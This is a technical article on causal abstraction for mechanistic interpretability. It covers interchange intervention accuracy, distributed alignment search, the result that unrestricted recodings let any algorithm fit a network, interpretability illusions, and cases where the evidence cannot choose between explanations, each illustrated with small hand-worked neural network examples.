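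The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues describes how to build τ from ordinary runs, by pairing the activations on each input with the value of H's node on the same input. The explanation fails if one activation is paired with two different values. In the addition network, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 2, 3) both give T = 5, but S is 3 for the first and 6 for the second, so this check would have revealed the mistake without any intervention. The check is less useful in a large network, where activations are long lists of real numbers and two inputs rarely give exactly the same list.

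IIA also covers fewer interventions than the 2023 definition, which applies to every value a group of nodes could take. Interchange interventions use only values that some input produces. The 2025 version narrows the claim to match by letting τ be undefined for activations that never occur. IIA also doesn't directly compare anything inside H with the network, so an explanation can score 100% even if it includes invented steps, as long as those steps don't affect the output.

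Descriptions of the metric sometimes don't make this difference clear. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines abstraction itself through interchange interventions on all pairs of base and source inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether mechanistic explanations are unique, treats perfect IIA for every variable as an indication that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. This is correct for effects on the output, but the bracket example shows that effects on intermediate nodes can differ.

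Researchers can check the full equation for a small enough network. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. H computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 ways to swap one intermediate node and 531,441 ways to swap both from separate sources. The paper's accompanying code verifies the equation on these interventions. A language model has too many inputs for this, so researchers test a sample and report the IIA.

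### Finding the right place to intervene

So far, we have assumed that the experimenter knows where in the network to look. In practice, finding the right place is a large part of the work. Researchers first choose an algorithm and then search the network for it, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls "what-then-where".

Geiger and colleagues (2021) did this search by trying many locations in networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences were artificial and full of words such as "every", "not every" and "no". A tree-shaped algorithm generated the correct answers by working out the relation between matching words, then between phrases, and finally between whole sentences. Each candidate for H was a version of this algorithm that kept only one of the intermediate relations. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the test questions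 right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46% right. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partly realised the algorithm's structure, but they gave no sign that the LSTM did. This may explain why BERT did better, though the experiment leaves open what BERT did the rest of the time.

Trying locations one by one is impractical because a variable of H might correspond to any set of neurons in any layer, and Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possibilities astronomically large. Its researchers used probes and similar tools to narrow the search. They also developed interchange intervention training, which avoids the search. The experimenter picks a location in advance and trains the network until swaps at that location have the effects that H predicts. This method produces a network with a known structure, but it can't explain an existing network.

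Even a complete search over sets of neurons could miss the right answer, because a network may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this in 2023 with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Its two neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so neither neuron corresponds to a single input. Suppose H has one node for each input, with the first node matched to h₁ and the second to h₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first node makes both inputs in H equal to 1, so H outputs "true". The same swap in the network combines h₁ = 0.60 from the source with h₂ = 0.94 from the base. These add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

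Of the 16 possible swaps of h₁, this is the only one that goes wrong, so an experimenter who tried a few pairs could easily have accepted the match. The better response is to change the coordinates. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates y₁ and y₂, which equal x₁ and x₂:

| | h₁ | h₂ | y₁ | y₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | false |
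| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 1.88 | true |
| Base with h₁ swapped | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.54 | false |
| Base with y₁ swapped | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 1.88 | true |

Swapping the neuron h₁ changes both inputs, leaving the network with 0.88 of one and 0.68 of the other. Swapping y₁ changes only the first input, and every swap then has the effect that H predicts. The first test failed because of the choice of coordinates, even though the network has the structure that H describes.

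### Distributed alignment search

In this example one can read the rotation off the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that the 2023 paper introduced, learns the rotation for networks where nobody can. It works as follows:

1. Choose H, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates to reserve for each variable of H.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's activations. Mathematically this is an orthogonal matrix, which changes the coordinates but loses no information.
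3. Pick a base input and one or more source inputs, run the network on each, and rotate the activations of the layer.
4. In the rotated base activations, overwrite the coordinates reserved for a variable with those from its source.
5. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run on it.
6. Carry out the matching interchange intervention in H, and measure how far the network's output is from the output of H.
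7. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce that difference, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat from step 3 with new inputs.

The adjustment in step 7 uses gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. The experimenter then computes the IIA of swaps in the learned coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on two tasks that their networks had learned perfectly. The first was hierarchical equality, this time with a trained network. DAS found coordinates for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an IIA of 100%. In the second task, a language model judged whether one sentence entailed another that differed from it by a single word. H had one intermediate variable, for whether the word in the first sentence entails the word that replaces it in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS again found an alignment with an IIA of 100%.

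The two perfect scores meant different things. In the second network, the supposed entailment variable could be split into two parts, one for each word. At that point the network was storing the identities of the words, from which one can work out whether the first entails the second, rather than the relation itself. No such split was found in the equality network, so it seemed to store the relation separately from the shapes. Calling the second network's variable "entailment" isn't false under the definition, since τ may translate a pair of words into their relation. But a reader would conclude that the network had already worked out the relation by that layer, and IIA can't show whether it had.

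DAS requires the experimenter to guess how many coordinates each variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this guess with Boundless DAS, which learns the sizes along with the rotation. Boundless DAS gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, so a swap can partially replace a coordinate during the search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method more generally, allowing any learnable invertible function instead of a rotation and setting aside some coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

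These searches also change what the score means. When an experimenter tests one location chosen in advance, the IIA could easily be low, so a high one is informative. DAS tries a huge number of alignments and keeps one that makes H look right. A high score then shows that a suitable alignment exists among those allowed, which is less surprising the more alignments were allowed. A low score might mean that H is wrong or that gradient descent missed the right rotation.

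### Interventions that edit a mechanism

A swap in rotated coordinates doesn't fit the usual definition of an intervention. In the "and" network, the new value of h₁ depends partly on the source input and partly on what the network would have computed for the base. The older theory allowed hard interventions, which fix a node at a constant value, and soft interventions, which replace the node's equation with another. Both discard the old equation. The main theoretical addition in the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues is the interventional, which turns the old equation into a new one.

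For example, let X be a whole number from 0 to 9, and let Y be true if X is more than 5. Setting Y to true is a hard intervention, and making Y true if X is at most 5 is a soft one. Reversing whatever Y would have been is an interventional, because its effect depends on the equation Y already had.

This category is so broad that it includes every way of turning one model into another with the same variables. To behave like ordinary interventions, interventionals must meet two requirements. If two of them target different things, their order must not matter. If they target the same thing, the second must override the first. Reversing Y fails the second requirement, because reversing twice restores the original value. Fixing one digit of a number meets both. Starting from 472, setting the tens digit to 0 and the units digit to 9 gives 409 in either order, and setting the tens digit again overrides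 the earlier choice. The digits therefore behave like separate variables, even though the model has only one node for the whole number.

Geiger and colleagues use this to define the "features" that a network is built from. A set of features is any set of variables that has these two properties and can be obtained from the network's activations by a reversible translation. Rotations would be enough if networks always represented concepts as directions, but Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build that hypothesis into the theory. They mention small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one item at a time) whose representations no rotation can separate. However, with no limit on the translation, almost any algorithm can be made to fit almost any network.

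### Degrees of faithfulness, and the claim to unify the field

The equation almost never holds exactly for real networks and simple explanations, so the 2025 paper also defines approximate abstraction. The user chooses a measure of similarity between the two sides of the equation, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the results, such as the average. IIA is the special case that scores 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't, then takes the average.

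These choices can change how accurate an explanation appears. One of the paper's examples amounts to predicting the last digit of a sum by adding the last digits of the two numbers without dropping the ten. For 17 + 28, the explanation gives 15, while the true last digit is 5. Over all pairs of last digits, the explanation is right 55% of the time, its average error is 4.5, and its worst error is 10. Geiger and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because someone concerned with safety may need perfect agreement on certain inputs and care less about the rest. But it also means that two published scores are comparable only if their authors made the same choices.

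The paper's most ambitious claim is that causal abstraction provides a common language for all of mechanistic interpretability. Geiger (2023) had said in an earlier talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, that he thought pretty much everything in the field fitted the framework. The paper goes through the methods one by one, treating those that only compare inputs and outputs, for instance, as abstractions with two nodes. Measuring how much of an input's effect passes through one component requires three nodes in a chain. A sparse autoencoder counts as a reversible translation of the activations if it reconstructs them perfectly, though the paper notes that this never happens in practice.

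Causal abstraction fits methods based on ablation less closely. For these methods, H has an input, an output, and a third node that records only whether the ablation has taken place. No node represents the concept or circuit that the researchers are studying. The paper handles causal scrubbing in the same way. Redwood Research's method starts from a detailed high-level graph but uses it only to decide which activations to swap, and never intervenes in it. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the method with a separate three-node graph, which leaves out the detailed explanation.

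The claim holds in the sense that one can write each method as a relation between two causal models. This is partly because the paper relies on exact transformations, with τ, ω and the permitted interventions chosen to suit each method, a freedom Beckers and Halpern had objected to in 2019. Writing a method in this language therefore doesn't show that it tests what constructive abstraction tests. The paper notes that ablation can reveal whether a network uses a concept but not how. It makes a similar distinction for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. One can define ω to cover steering, but because steering may use activations that no input would produce, success shows how to control the network and may reveal nothing about how it reasons.

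## When an unrestricted mapping lets any algorithm fit

DAS looks for an explanation's variables in rotated coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping of a layer's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if all such mappings are allowed, then under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task.

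Their setup is the same as in DAS, except that any reversible function, called the recoding, can replace the rotation that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. The network's inputs and outputs can't be recoded, so H must take the same inputs as the network, and its output must match the answer to which the network gives the highest probability.

### The five assumptions

| Assumption | What the proof uses it for | How plausible it is |
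|---|---|---|
| One could list the possible inputs one by one. | There are always unused activations left over. | This holds for text and digital images. |
| Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. | Every layer still holds the whole input. | It is almost certain for an untrained transformer with unlimited numerical precision. A small trained network showed no collisions on 1,280,000 inputs. |
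| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output. | The recoding can produce any output that H predicts. | Some language models can never rank certain words first, but this seems rare. |
| The network has room for every node of H, in the right order, with a spare coordinate in each layer. | Each node gets a coordinate of its own. | Large networks have room for most reasonable algorithms. |
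| The network gives the right answer on every input. | H must also predict runs without any swap. | Researchers rarely try to explain how a network does a task that it can't do. |

Only the last assumption concerns which function the network computes, and it requires no more than extensional equality. The others require that the network is big enough, loses no information about the input and can still produce every output.

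### A perfect map for a wrong explanation

A tiny network shows how the proof works. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer copies them, so h₁ = a and h₂ = b. The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

Suppose someone proposes an H that first computes M, whether a and b are equal, and then outputs "true" if M is true and a is 1. H agrees with the network on all four inputs, but the network never works out whether a and b are equal. To make H fit anyway, we number the four hidden states and write each number twice:

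| Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | New coordinates (p, q) | M |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | true |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | false |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3) | false |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | true |

We use p for M and leave q spare. Each coordinate identifies the input on its own, so τ can map p to M, with 1 and 4 mapped to "true" and 2 and 3 to "false".

Now take (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. Copying p from the source changes the base's coordinates from (3, 3) to (1, 3). H predicts "true", since M is true for the source and a is 1 in the base. No input produces the coordinates (1, 3), so we can choose which activations they stand for. We pick h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, which add up to 3, and the network outputs "true", as H predicted.

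Of the 12 mixed pairs of coordinates, such as (1, 3), H predicts "true" for three and "false" for nine. There are infinitely many unused activations on each side of the 1.5 threshold, so we can give each mixed pair its own activation on the side that matches H's prediction, and the recoding stays reversible. IIA is then 100% on all 16 combinations of base and source. This is not evidence that the network computes M, because we wrote H's predictions into the recoding.

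The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The inputs and swaps produce only countably many hidden states, so each state can have a code that any one of its coordinates is enough to identify. The spare coordinate preserves the information that later nodes need. A network's output changes continuously with its activations, so if some activations give one answer by a clear margin, all activations in a small region around them give the same answer. That region contains uncountably many points, so every mixed code can have its own point there.

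If "the network implements this algorithm" means only that some recoding makes every swap work, then the theorem leaves the claim with little content. By that definition, a large enough network that sorts lists would implement both mergesort and quicksort. Causal abstraction was meant to detect differences in how algorithms compute the same function, and it can't do that without a limit on the recoding.

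### What the experiments found

A proof that a recoding exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. The construction requires complete knowledge of the activations and of how the network responds to them, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to an extreme form of overfitting. They therefore tested whether a recoding could be learned from examples.

The first experiments used hierarchical equality, the task of deciding whether two pairs are both equal or both unequal. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. The team compared three kinds of recoding: none, with a search for the best neurons; a rotation, as in DAS; and a RevNet, a reversible neural network that they could make larger or smaller. They tried three versions of H:

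- H computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the results.
- H computes only whether the first pair is equal, then does the rest in one step.
- H copies the first item, then does the rest in one step.

With a rotation, IIA for the first two versions fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher might conclude that the network no longer held the separate equalities there. With a RevNet, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence for that conclusion. The largest RevNets reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

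The third version of H stayed near 50% with every kind of recoding, although the theorem suggests that a suitable one exists. The RevNet seems to have been too small. It got over 99% of its training swaps right when there were 1,000 of them, but never more than 55% when there were 1,280,000. The network did keep different inputs apart, but some were very close together. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, and the closest that disagreed on at least one were 0.015 apart. So the difficulty of learning a recoding protects against some wrong explanations, but this protection depends on the size of the RevNet.

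The second set of experiments used open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". H had one intermediate node, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a RevNet, IIA in the middle layer was 100% for untrained models of every size. After training, it was lower for the two smallest models, possibly because late training had made their activations harder to tell apart.

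The team also followed the largest model through training. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000, but with an eight-layer RevNet its IIA was nearly perfect from the start. With RevNets of one or two layers, IIA became perfect only later. With a rotation, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end.

The untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They also can't satisfy the full definition of abstraction, because when the base and source are the same input, the model gives its usual wrong answer under any recoding. They can score 100% only because a random sample of pairs contains few or no such cases. Sutter and colleagues report the model's ordinary accuracy beside its IIA, which exposes this problem but doesn't help detect a wrong explanation of a model that can do the task.

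The learned recodings worked on sentences outside the training set, but IIA was low when the test sentences used a separate set of names. The recodings evidently relied on information about particular names, which is irrelevant to an explanation in terms of word order.

### Does everything compute everything?

Philosophers have worried about a similar problem for decades. Suppose a traffic light program goes from red to green to amber. A rock warming in the sun goes from 10 to 11 to 12 degrees, and we could label those temperatures "red", "green" and "amber". If implementing a program only means passing through matching states in the right order, the rock implements the traffic light program, and with different labels it implements other programs too.

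Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this kind against simple accounts of computation. David Chalmers replied that a computational state has several parts, each of which needs its own counterpart in the physical system, and that the causal relations between the parts must match. The rock's single temperature has no such parts. He also required the match to hold in circumstances that didn't occur, which labelling one sequence of temperatures doesn't establish.

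In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make this requirement precise. On their account, a system implements a computation only if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after some reversible translation. They recognise that Sutter's theorem is a stronger triviality argument than the older ones. Chalmers's conditions don't exclude the example with M, because the parts match and every swap has the predicted effect.

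Nevertheless, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept their condition as sufficient for implementation too. They favour a theory on which a causal explanation identifies what one could change to alter the outcome. The recoding in the proof provides this, because it lets someone control each node of H separately. They suggest that the theorem might even be good news, like results showing that any agent that behaves successfully must have a certain internal structure.

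Geiger and colleagues concede a great deal in this reply. In the example with M, we could control the network only because we had already used H to decide where each swap should lead. The recoding lets us make the network behave like H, but it doesn't show how the network reached its answers before we intervened. Geiger and colleagues add that the required interventions may be too complex to carry out, and that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them. Sutter and colleagues did have that difficulty with the version of H that copies the first item, but the other two versions fitted almost perfectly.

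Geiger and colleagues describe a problem case for their own account. A circuit for hierarchical equality computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, which it computes directly from all four items. It outputs D₂ and never uses D₁. The familiar two-step algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then outputs whether B₁ and B₂ agree. We can translate the circuit into this algorithm by setting B₁ equal to D₁ and defining B₂ as whether D₁ and D₂ agree. For example, if the first pair matches and the second doesn't, D₁ is true and D₂ is false, so B₂ is correctly false.

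Most people would say that this circuit doesn't use the two-step algorithm. To set B₁, an experimenter also has to rewrite the equation for D₂, because D₁ has no effect on the output. Yet the translation is reversible and all the swaps work. Geiger and colleagues themselves judge that the circuit also meets Harding's three criteria for representation: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Adding those criteria therefore doesn't solve the problem if "use" can include such elaborate interventions.

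As a remedy, Geiger and colleagues suggest asking what an explanation predicts about new cases. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces has a general way of judging sameness, she should also be able to compare arrows. Similarly, an algorithm that a network really uses should help us predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. They accept that this test goes beyond their definition of implementation and may require restricting the translation.

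### What a restriction to linear maps assumes

The obvious restriction, allowing only rotations, excludes the false explanation with M. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, H predicts "true". But if we reserve one rotated coordinate for M, no rotation can bring h₁ + h₂ above 1.21 after the swap. This is below the threshold of 1.5, so the network outputs "false". Reserving both coordinates doesn't help, since the swap then replaces the base with the source, for which the network also outputs "false".

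The case for rotations rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each variable in a flat subspace of its activations, such as a line or plane. This is plausible because later parts of the network can easily extract such information with weighted sums. But networks also apply non-linear functions, so Sutter and colleagues see no reason to assume in advance that all information is stored this way.

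The evidence on whether neural networks store variables linearly is mixed. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Some researchers count the circle as linear because it lies in a plane, which a rotation can separate from the rest of the activations. Small recurrent networks provide clearer counterexamples. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. However, most searches of such models had looked only for linear variables, so the absence of counterexamples is less informative.

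The same circularity affects the Pythia results. Because IIA with a rotation followed the model's accuracy, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the model stored word order linearly, but they say they can't justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes gave an IIA above the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may contribute part of the solution.

### A rotation can mislead too

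In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that can arise in methods such as DAS. Swapping part of a layer's activations may have the predicted effect because it activates a parallel pathway, even if the network doesn't normally use that part for the task.

Three neurons are enough to see how this could happen. Let the input be a number x, and let

h₁ = 2x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

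output = h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and it gets there through h₃. Nothing reads h₁, and h₂ is always 0. Now rotate the first two neurons so that one coordinate is proportional to h₁ + h₂ and the other to h₁ − h₂, and swap only the first:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Base after the swap | 6 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

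The output changes from 1 to 5, as it should if the coordinate held x. The swap gives the right output for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. But it does this by setting h₂ to 4, a value h₂ never has in an ordinary run. Replacing both h₁ and h₂ with their values from any other input would leave the output unchanged, so the network doesn't need them.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on one's definition of causality. The example supports the second point. In rotated coordinates, the output equals half of (h₁ + h₂), minus half of (h₁ − h₂), plus h₃. On an ordinary input these terms are x, −x and x. One can therefore say that h₁ + h₂ affects the output but that another coordinate always cancels its effect. The equations are correct in both sets of coordinates,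 so they don't determine which description is right. A preference for h₃ has to rest on a further assumption, such as that neurons are more natural units than their combinations, or that an explanation shouldn't invoke effects that always cancel.

### Measuring how much the map contributes

Researchers had a similar debate about probes some years earlier. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network never computes, while a weak one can miss a property that is there. Proposed solutions included testing how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how many bits are needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues say the field never settled the matter.

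The second of these ideas suits the Pythia results well. The RevNet needed for a perfect score got smaller as the model learned the task, so a curve of IIA against RevNet size would distinguish a trained model from an untrained one even when both can reach 100%.

A penalty on description length might be too small to exclude the recoding. In the example with M, the recoding needed 12 arbitrary entries, and with 1,000 inputs it would need 999,000, but a short program could generate the whole table. For each mixed code, the program would work out what H would output and pick an unused set of activations that gives the same output. It would be little longer than a second copy of H, even though the copy of H inside it is what makes the recoding illegitimate.

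Another option, which Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recommend in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is to apply the same method to a baseline network of the same design with random weights. Their title refers to a study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs of people under standard brain-scan analysis. For probes, they report that the comparison removes some false discoveries and makes many effects look much smaller. With an eight-layer RevNet, the Pythia result would fail this test, because the untrained model already scores 100%. With a rotation, there would be a real difference between the trained and untrained models to explain. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless call this a very low bar, and several incompatible explanations might all pass.

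Knowledge of the subject could also narrow the choice of maps. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 workshop poster by Salhan and Voudouris, proposes allowing only maps that fit known linguistic rules. For example, the "n" of "sen" changes to "ŋ" before "ge", giving "seŋge". If a network has a feature for this rule, switching the feature off should produce "senge". The poster also proposes a measure of how localised a representation is, but it reports no results. Restricting the maps this way might exclude a correct explanation if a network had learned the pattern by a rule that linguists hadn't thought of.

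### What a claim should say about its map

Sutter and colleagues define a version of abstraction relative to a stated class of maps. In a language built on this definition, anyone who wrote "H is an abstraction of L" would have to add the class, such as "under rotations" or "under RevNets of up to eight layers". Two researchers who used different classes would be making different claims. The definition doesn't determine which class to use, and Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case.

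A claim should also specify which inputs were used to find the map and which were used to test it, since the recodings for Pythia failed on new names. The false explanations above suggest two conditions on the map. The first is that swaps should leave the network in states close to those it enters on its own. This would exclude the three-neuron illusion, where h₂ jumps from 0 to 4, but not the recoding for M, because we could have placed (1, 3) at h₁ = 1.01 and h₂ = 1, close to an ordinary state.

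The other condition is a limit on how much the recoding may distort distances. It would exclude that version of the recoding for M, which gives neighbouring activations completely different coordinates, but not the three-neuron illusion, because a rotation preserves distances. A language would therefore need both conditions, each with its own number, and nobody has yet given a principled reason for choosing those numbers.

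## When the evidence cannot choose between explanations

The recodings that Sutter and colleagues learned were powerful enough to supply much of an explanation themselves. But a wrong explanation can also pass with the simplest map, which reads off the value of a node. This can happen because the inputs never separate two possible causes, or because the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone.

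### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a very small example. The low-level model L has inputs X₁ and X₂ and three further nodes, the last of which is the output:

X₃ = X₁

X₄ = X₂

X₅ = X₃

Every value is 0 or 1, and only two inputs occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the equations, X₁ determines the output and X₂ has no effect on it.

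The explanation H is a chain of three nodes, with Y₂ = Y₁ and Y₃ = Y₂. It would be a fair summary of L if Y₁ stood for X₁. The post makes Y₁ stand for X₂ instead, using the map

τ(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = (x₂, x₃, x₅)

On this reading, X₂ drives the output. The post's definition of abstraction allows interventions on the middle node of H. Setting Y₂ in H corresponds to setting X₃ in L. As usual, running L and translating the result must give the same values as translating the input and running H.

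| Input | Intervention | Values in L | Translated by τ | Values in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | Y₂ = 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | none | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | Y₂ = 0 | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | none | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The first four rows match, and the only other interventions set Y₂ to the value it already has, which changes nothing. H is therefore a valid abstraction on the two permitted inputs. It is wrong in the last row, which uses an input that never occurs.

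The post claims that the definition in the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues has the same fault. Whether this is true under the equation for constructive abstraction depends on how one groups the inputs. If Y₁ corresponds to X₂ alone, we can set X₂ to 1 on the input (0, 0). L still outputs 0 while H predicts 1, so H fails. But this test creates the input (0, 1), which is outside the stated domain. If Y₁ corresponds to the pair of inputs, as in the post, the only settings are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and H passes.

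Correlated internal nodes are easier to separate than correlated inputs, because an experimenter can intervene on one node without adding to the dataset, while separating the inputs requires new ones. X₃ and X₄ are also equal in every ordinary run, so someone might match Y₂ to X₄ by mistake. Setting X₄ to 1 on the input (0, 0) would reveal the error, because the output would stay at 0.

### Should the explanation carry a condition?

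One commenter on the post observed that any explanation could fail in a similar way. Given a network and an explanation that is valid on some list of inputs, we can define a second network that behaves identically on the list and differently on one further input. The explanation is valid for both networks on the list, but wrong about the second network on the new input. The post's author agreed and thought that researchers should work out which assumptions would exclude such cases. But the post makes a different point, that H misdescribes how L works even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where all its predictions are correct.

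Another commenter defended explanations with a narrow scope. The commenter argued that networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all ordinary inputs but break on specially constructed ones, and that explaining the typical case is still worthwhile. Such an explanation should state its conditions, the commenter suggested, so H should include the condition "x₁ = x₂". The author replied that this condition makes H's predictions correct but doesn't make H a good mechanistic explanation of L on those inputs.

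The author's answer seems right, given what the post takes explanations to be for. Someone who learns that a network adds its two inputs can predict the output for any new pair. H with its condition allows no prediction beyond the pairs on which it already works, and it still names the wrong cause. The version of H that names X₁ needs no condition, since it is correct on all four possible pairs. One could therefore prefer the explanation that needs the weakest condition, but an experimenter who has only the two pairs with equal inputs can't find out which one that is. The experimenter can truthfully report only the weaker claim that the output copies the value the two inputs share.

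The author believes that the puzzle has no easy fix and reveals a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction, but doesn't argue for this in the post. Any test that stays within the same dataset can run into this limitation, not just causal abstraction.

### Correlated features in causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing can also fail to distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one. Suppose a dataset has 50 film reviews, all favourable, and 50 restaurant reviews, all unfavourable. One component of a network detects whether a review is favourable, and the output depends only on that component. Someone proposes instead that it detects whether the review is about a film.

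Causal scrubbing replaces the component's activation with its activation on another review that is equivalent under the explanation, here any review on the same topic. Every such review also has the same sentiment, so the output never changes and the wrong explanation gets a perfect score.

A few exceptions would reveal the mistake. Suppose 5 of the film reviews are unfavourable and 5 of the restaurant reviews are favourable. Two randomly chosen reviews on the same topic then have the same sentiment with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so 18% of the swaps change the output. No swap allowed by the correct explanation would change it. If only 1% of the reviews on each topic were exceptions, about 2% of the swaps under the wrong explanation would change the output. Explanations of real networks rarely score 100%, so a researcher could easily dismiss a gap that small as noise.

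Collecting more reviews of bad films would solve the problem, but only if the researcher had already considered topic as an alternative explanation to sentiment. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the same difficulty for a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together within each pair, the method can't separate them.

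One could also change one feature inside the network without changing the feature it is correlated with, as with X₃ and X₄. This puts the network in a combination of states that it never enters by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that common interventions often have this effect. Some of the resulting changes are harmless because they don't affect behaviour, but others activate hidden pathways, as the swap in the three-neuron illusion did.

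### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when the data cover every possible input, several explanations may pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this with networks small enough for an exhaustive search. The first was trained to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team, based in Grenoble, ran four searches:

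| Search | What the team tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Every sub-network, run alone with the rest of the network deleted | 85 gave the right answer every time |
| Readings of a circuit | Every way to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fits their activations | 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total |
| Algorithms | Every formula for XOR made of AND, OR and NOT, up to three levels deep | 56 formulas, of which the team tested two on this network |
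| Places for an algorithm | Every way to match the steps of the two formulas to sets of neurons | 159 minimal matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula |

The first of the two formulas is "A or B, but not both", and the second is "A without B, or B without A". They give the same answers through different intermediate steps. When both inputs are true, for example, "A or B" is true, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both false.

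A network written by hand shows how both can fit. Let the inputs a and b be 0 or 1, and let

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₃ = max(0, a − b)

h₄ = max(0, b − a)

The network outputs "true" if h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is more than 0.5.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
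| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete h₃ and h₄, the remaining pair still computes XOR by the first formula, and if we delete h₁ and h₂ instead, the network computes it by the second. A search over circuits would accept both pairs.

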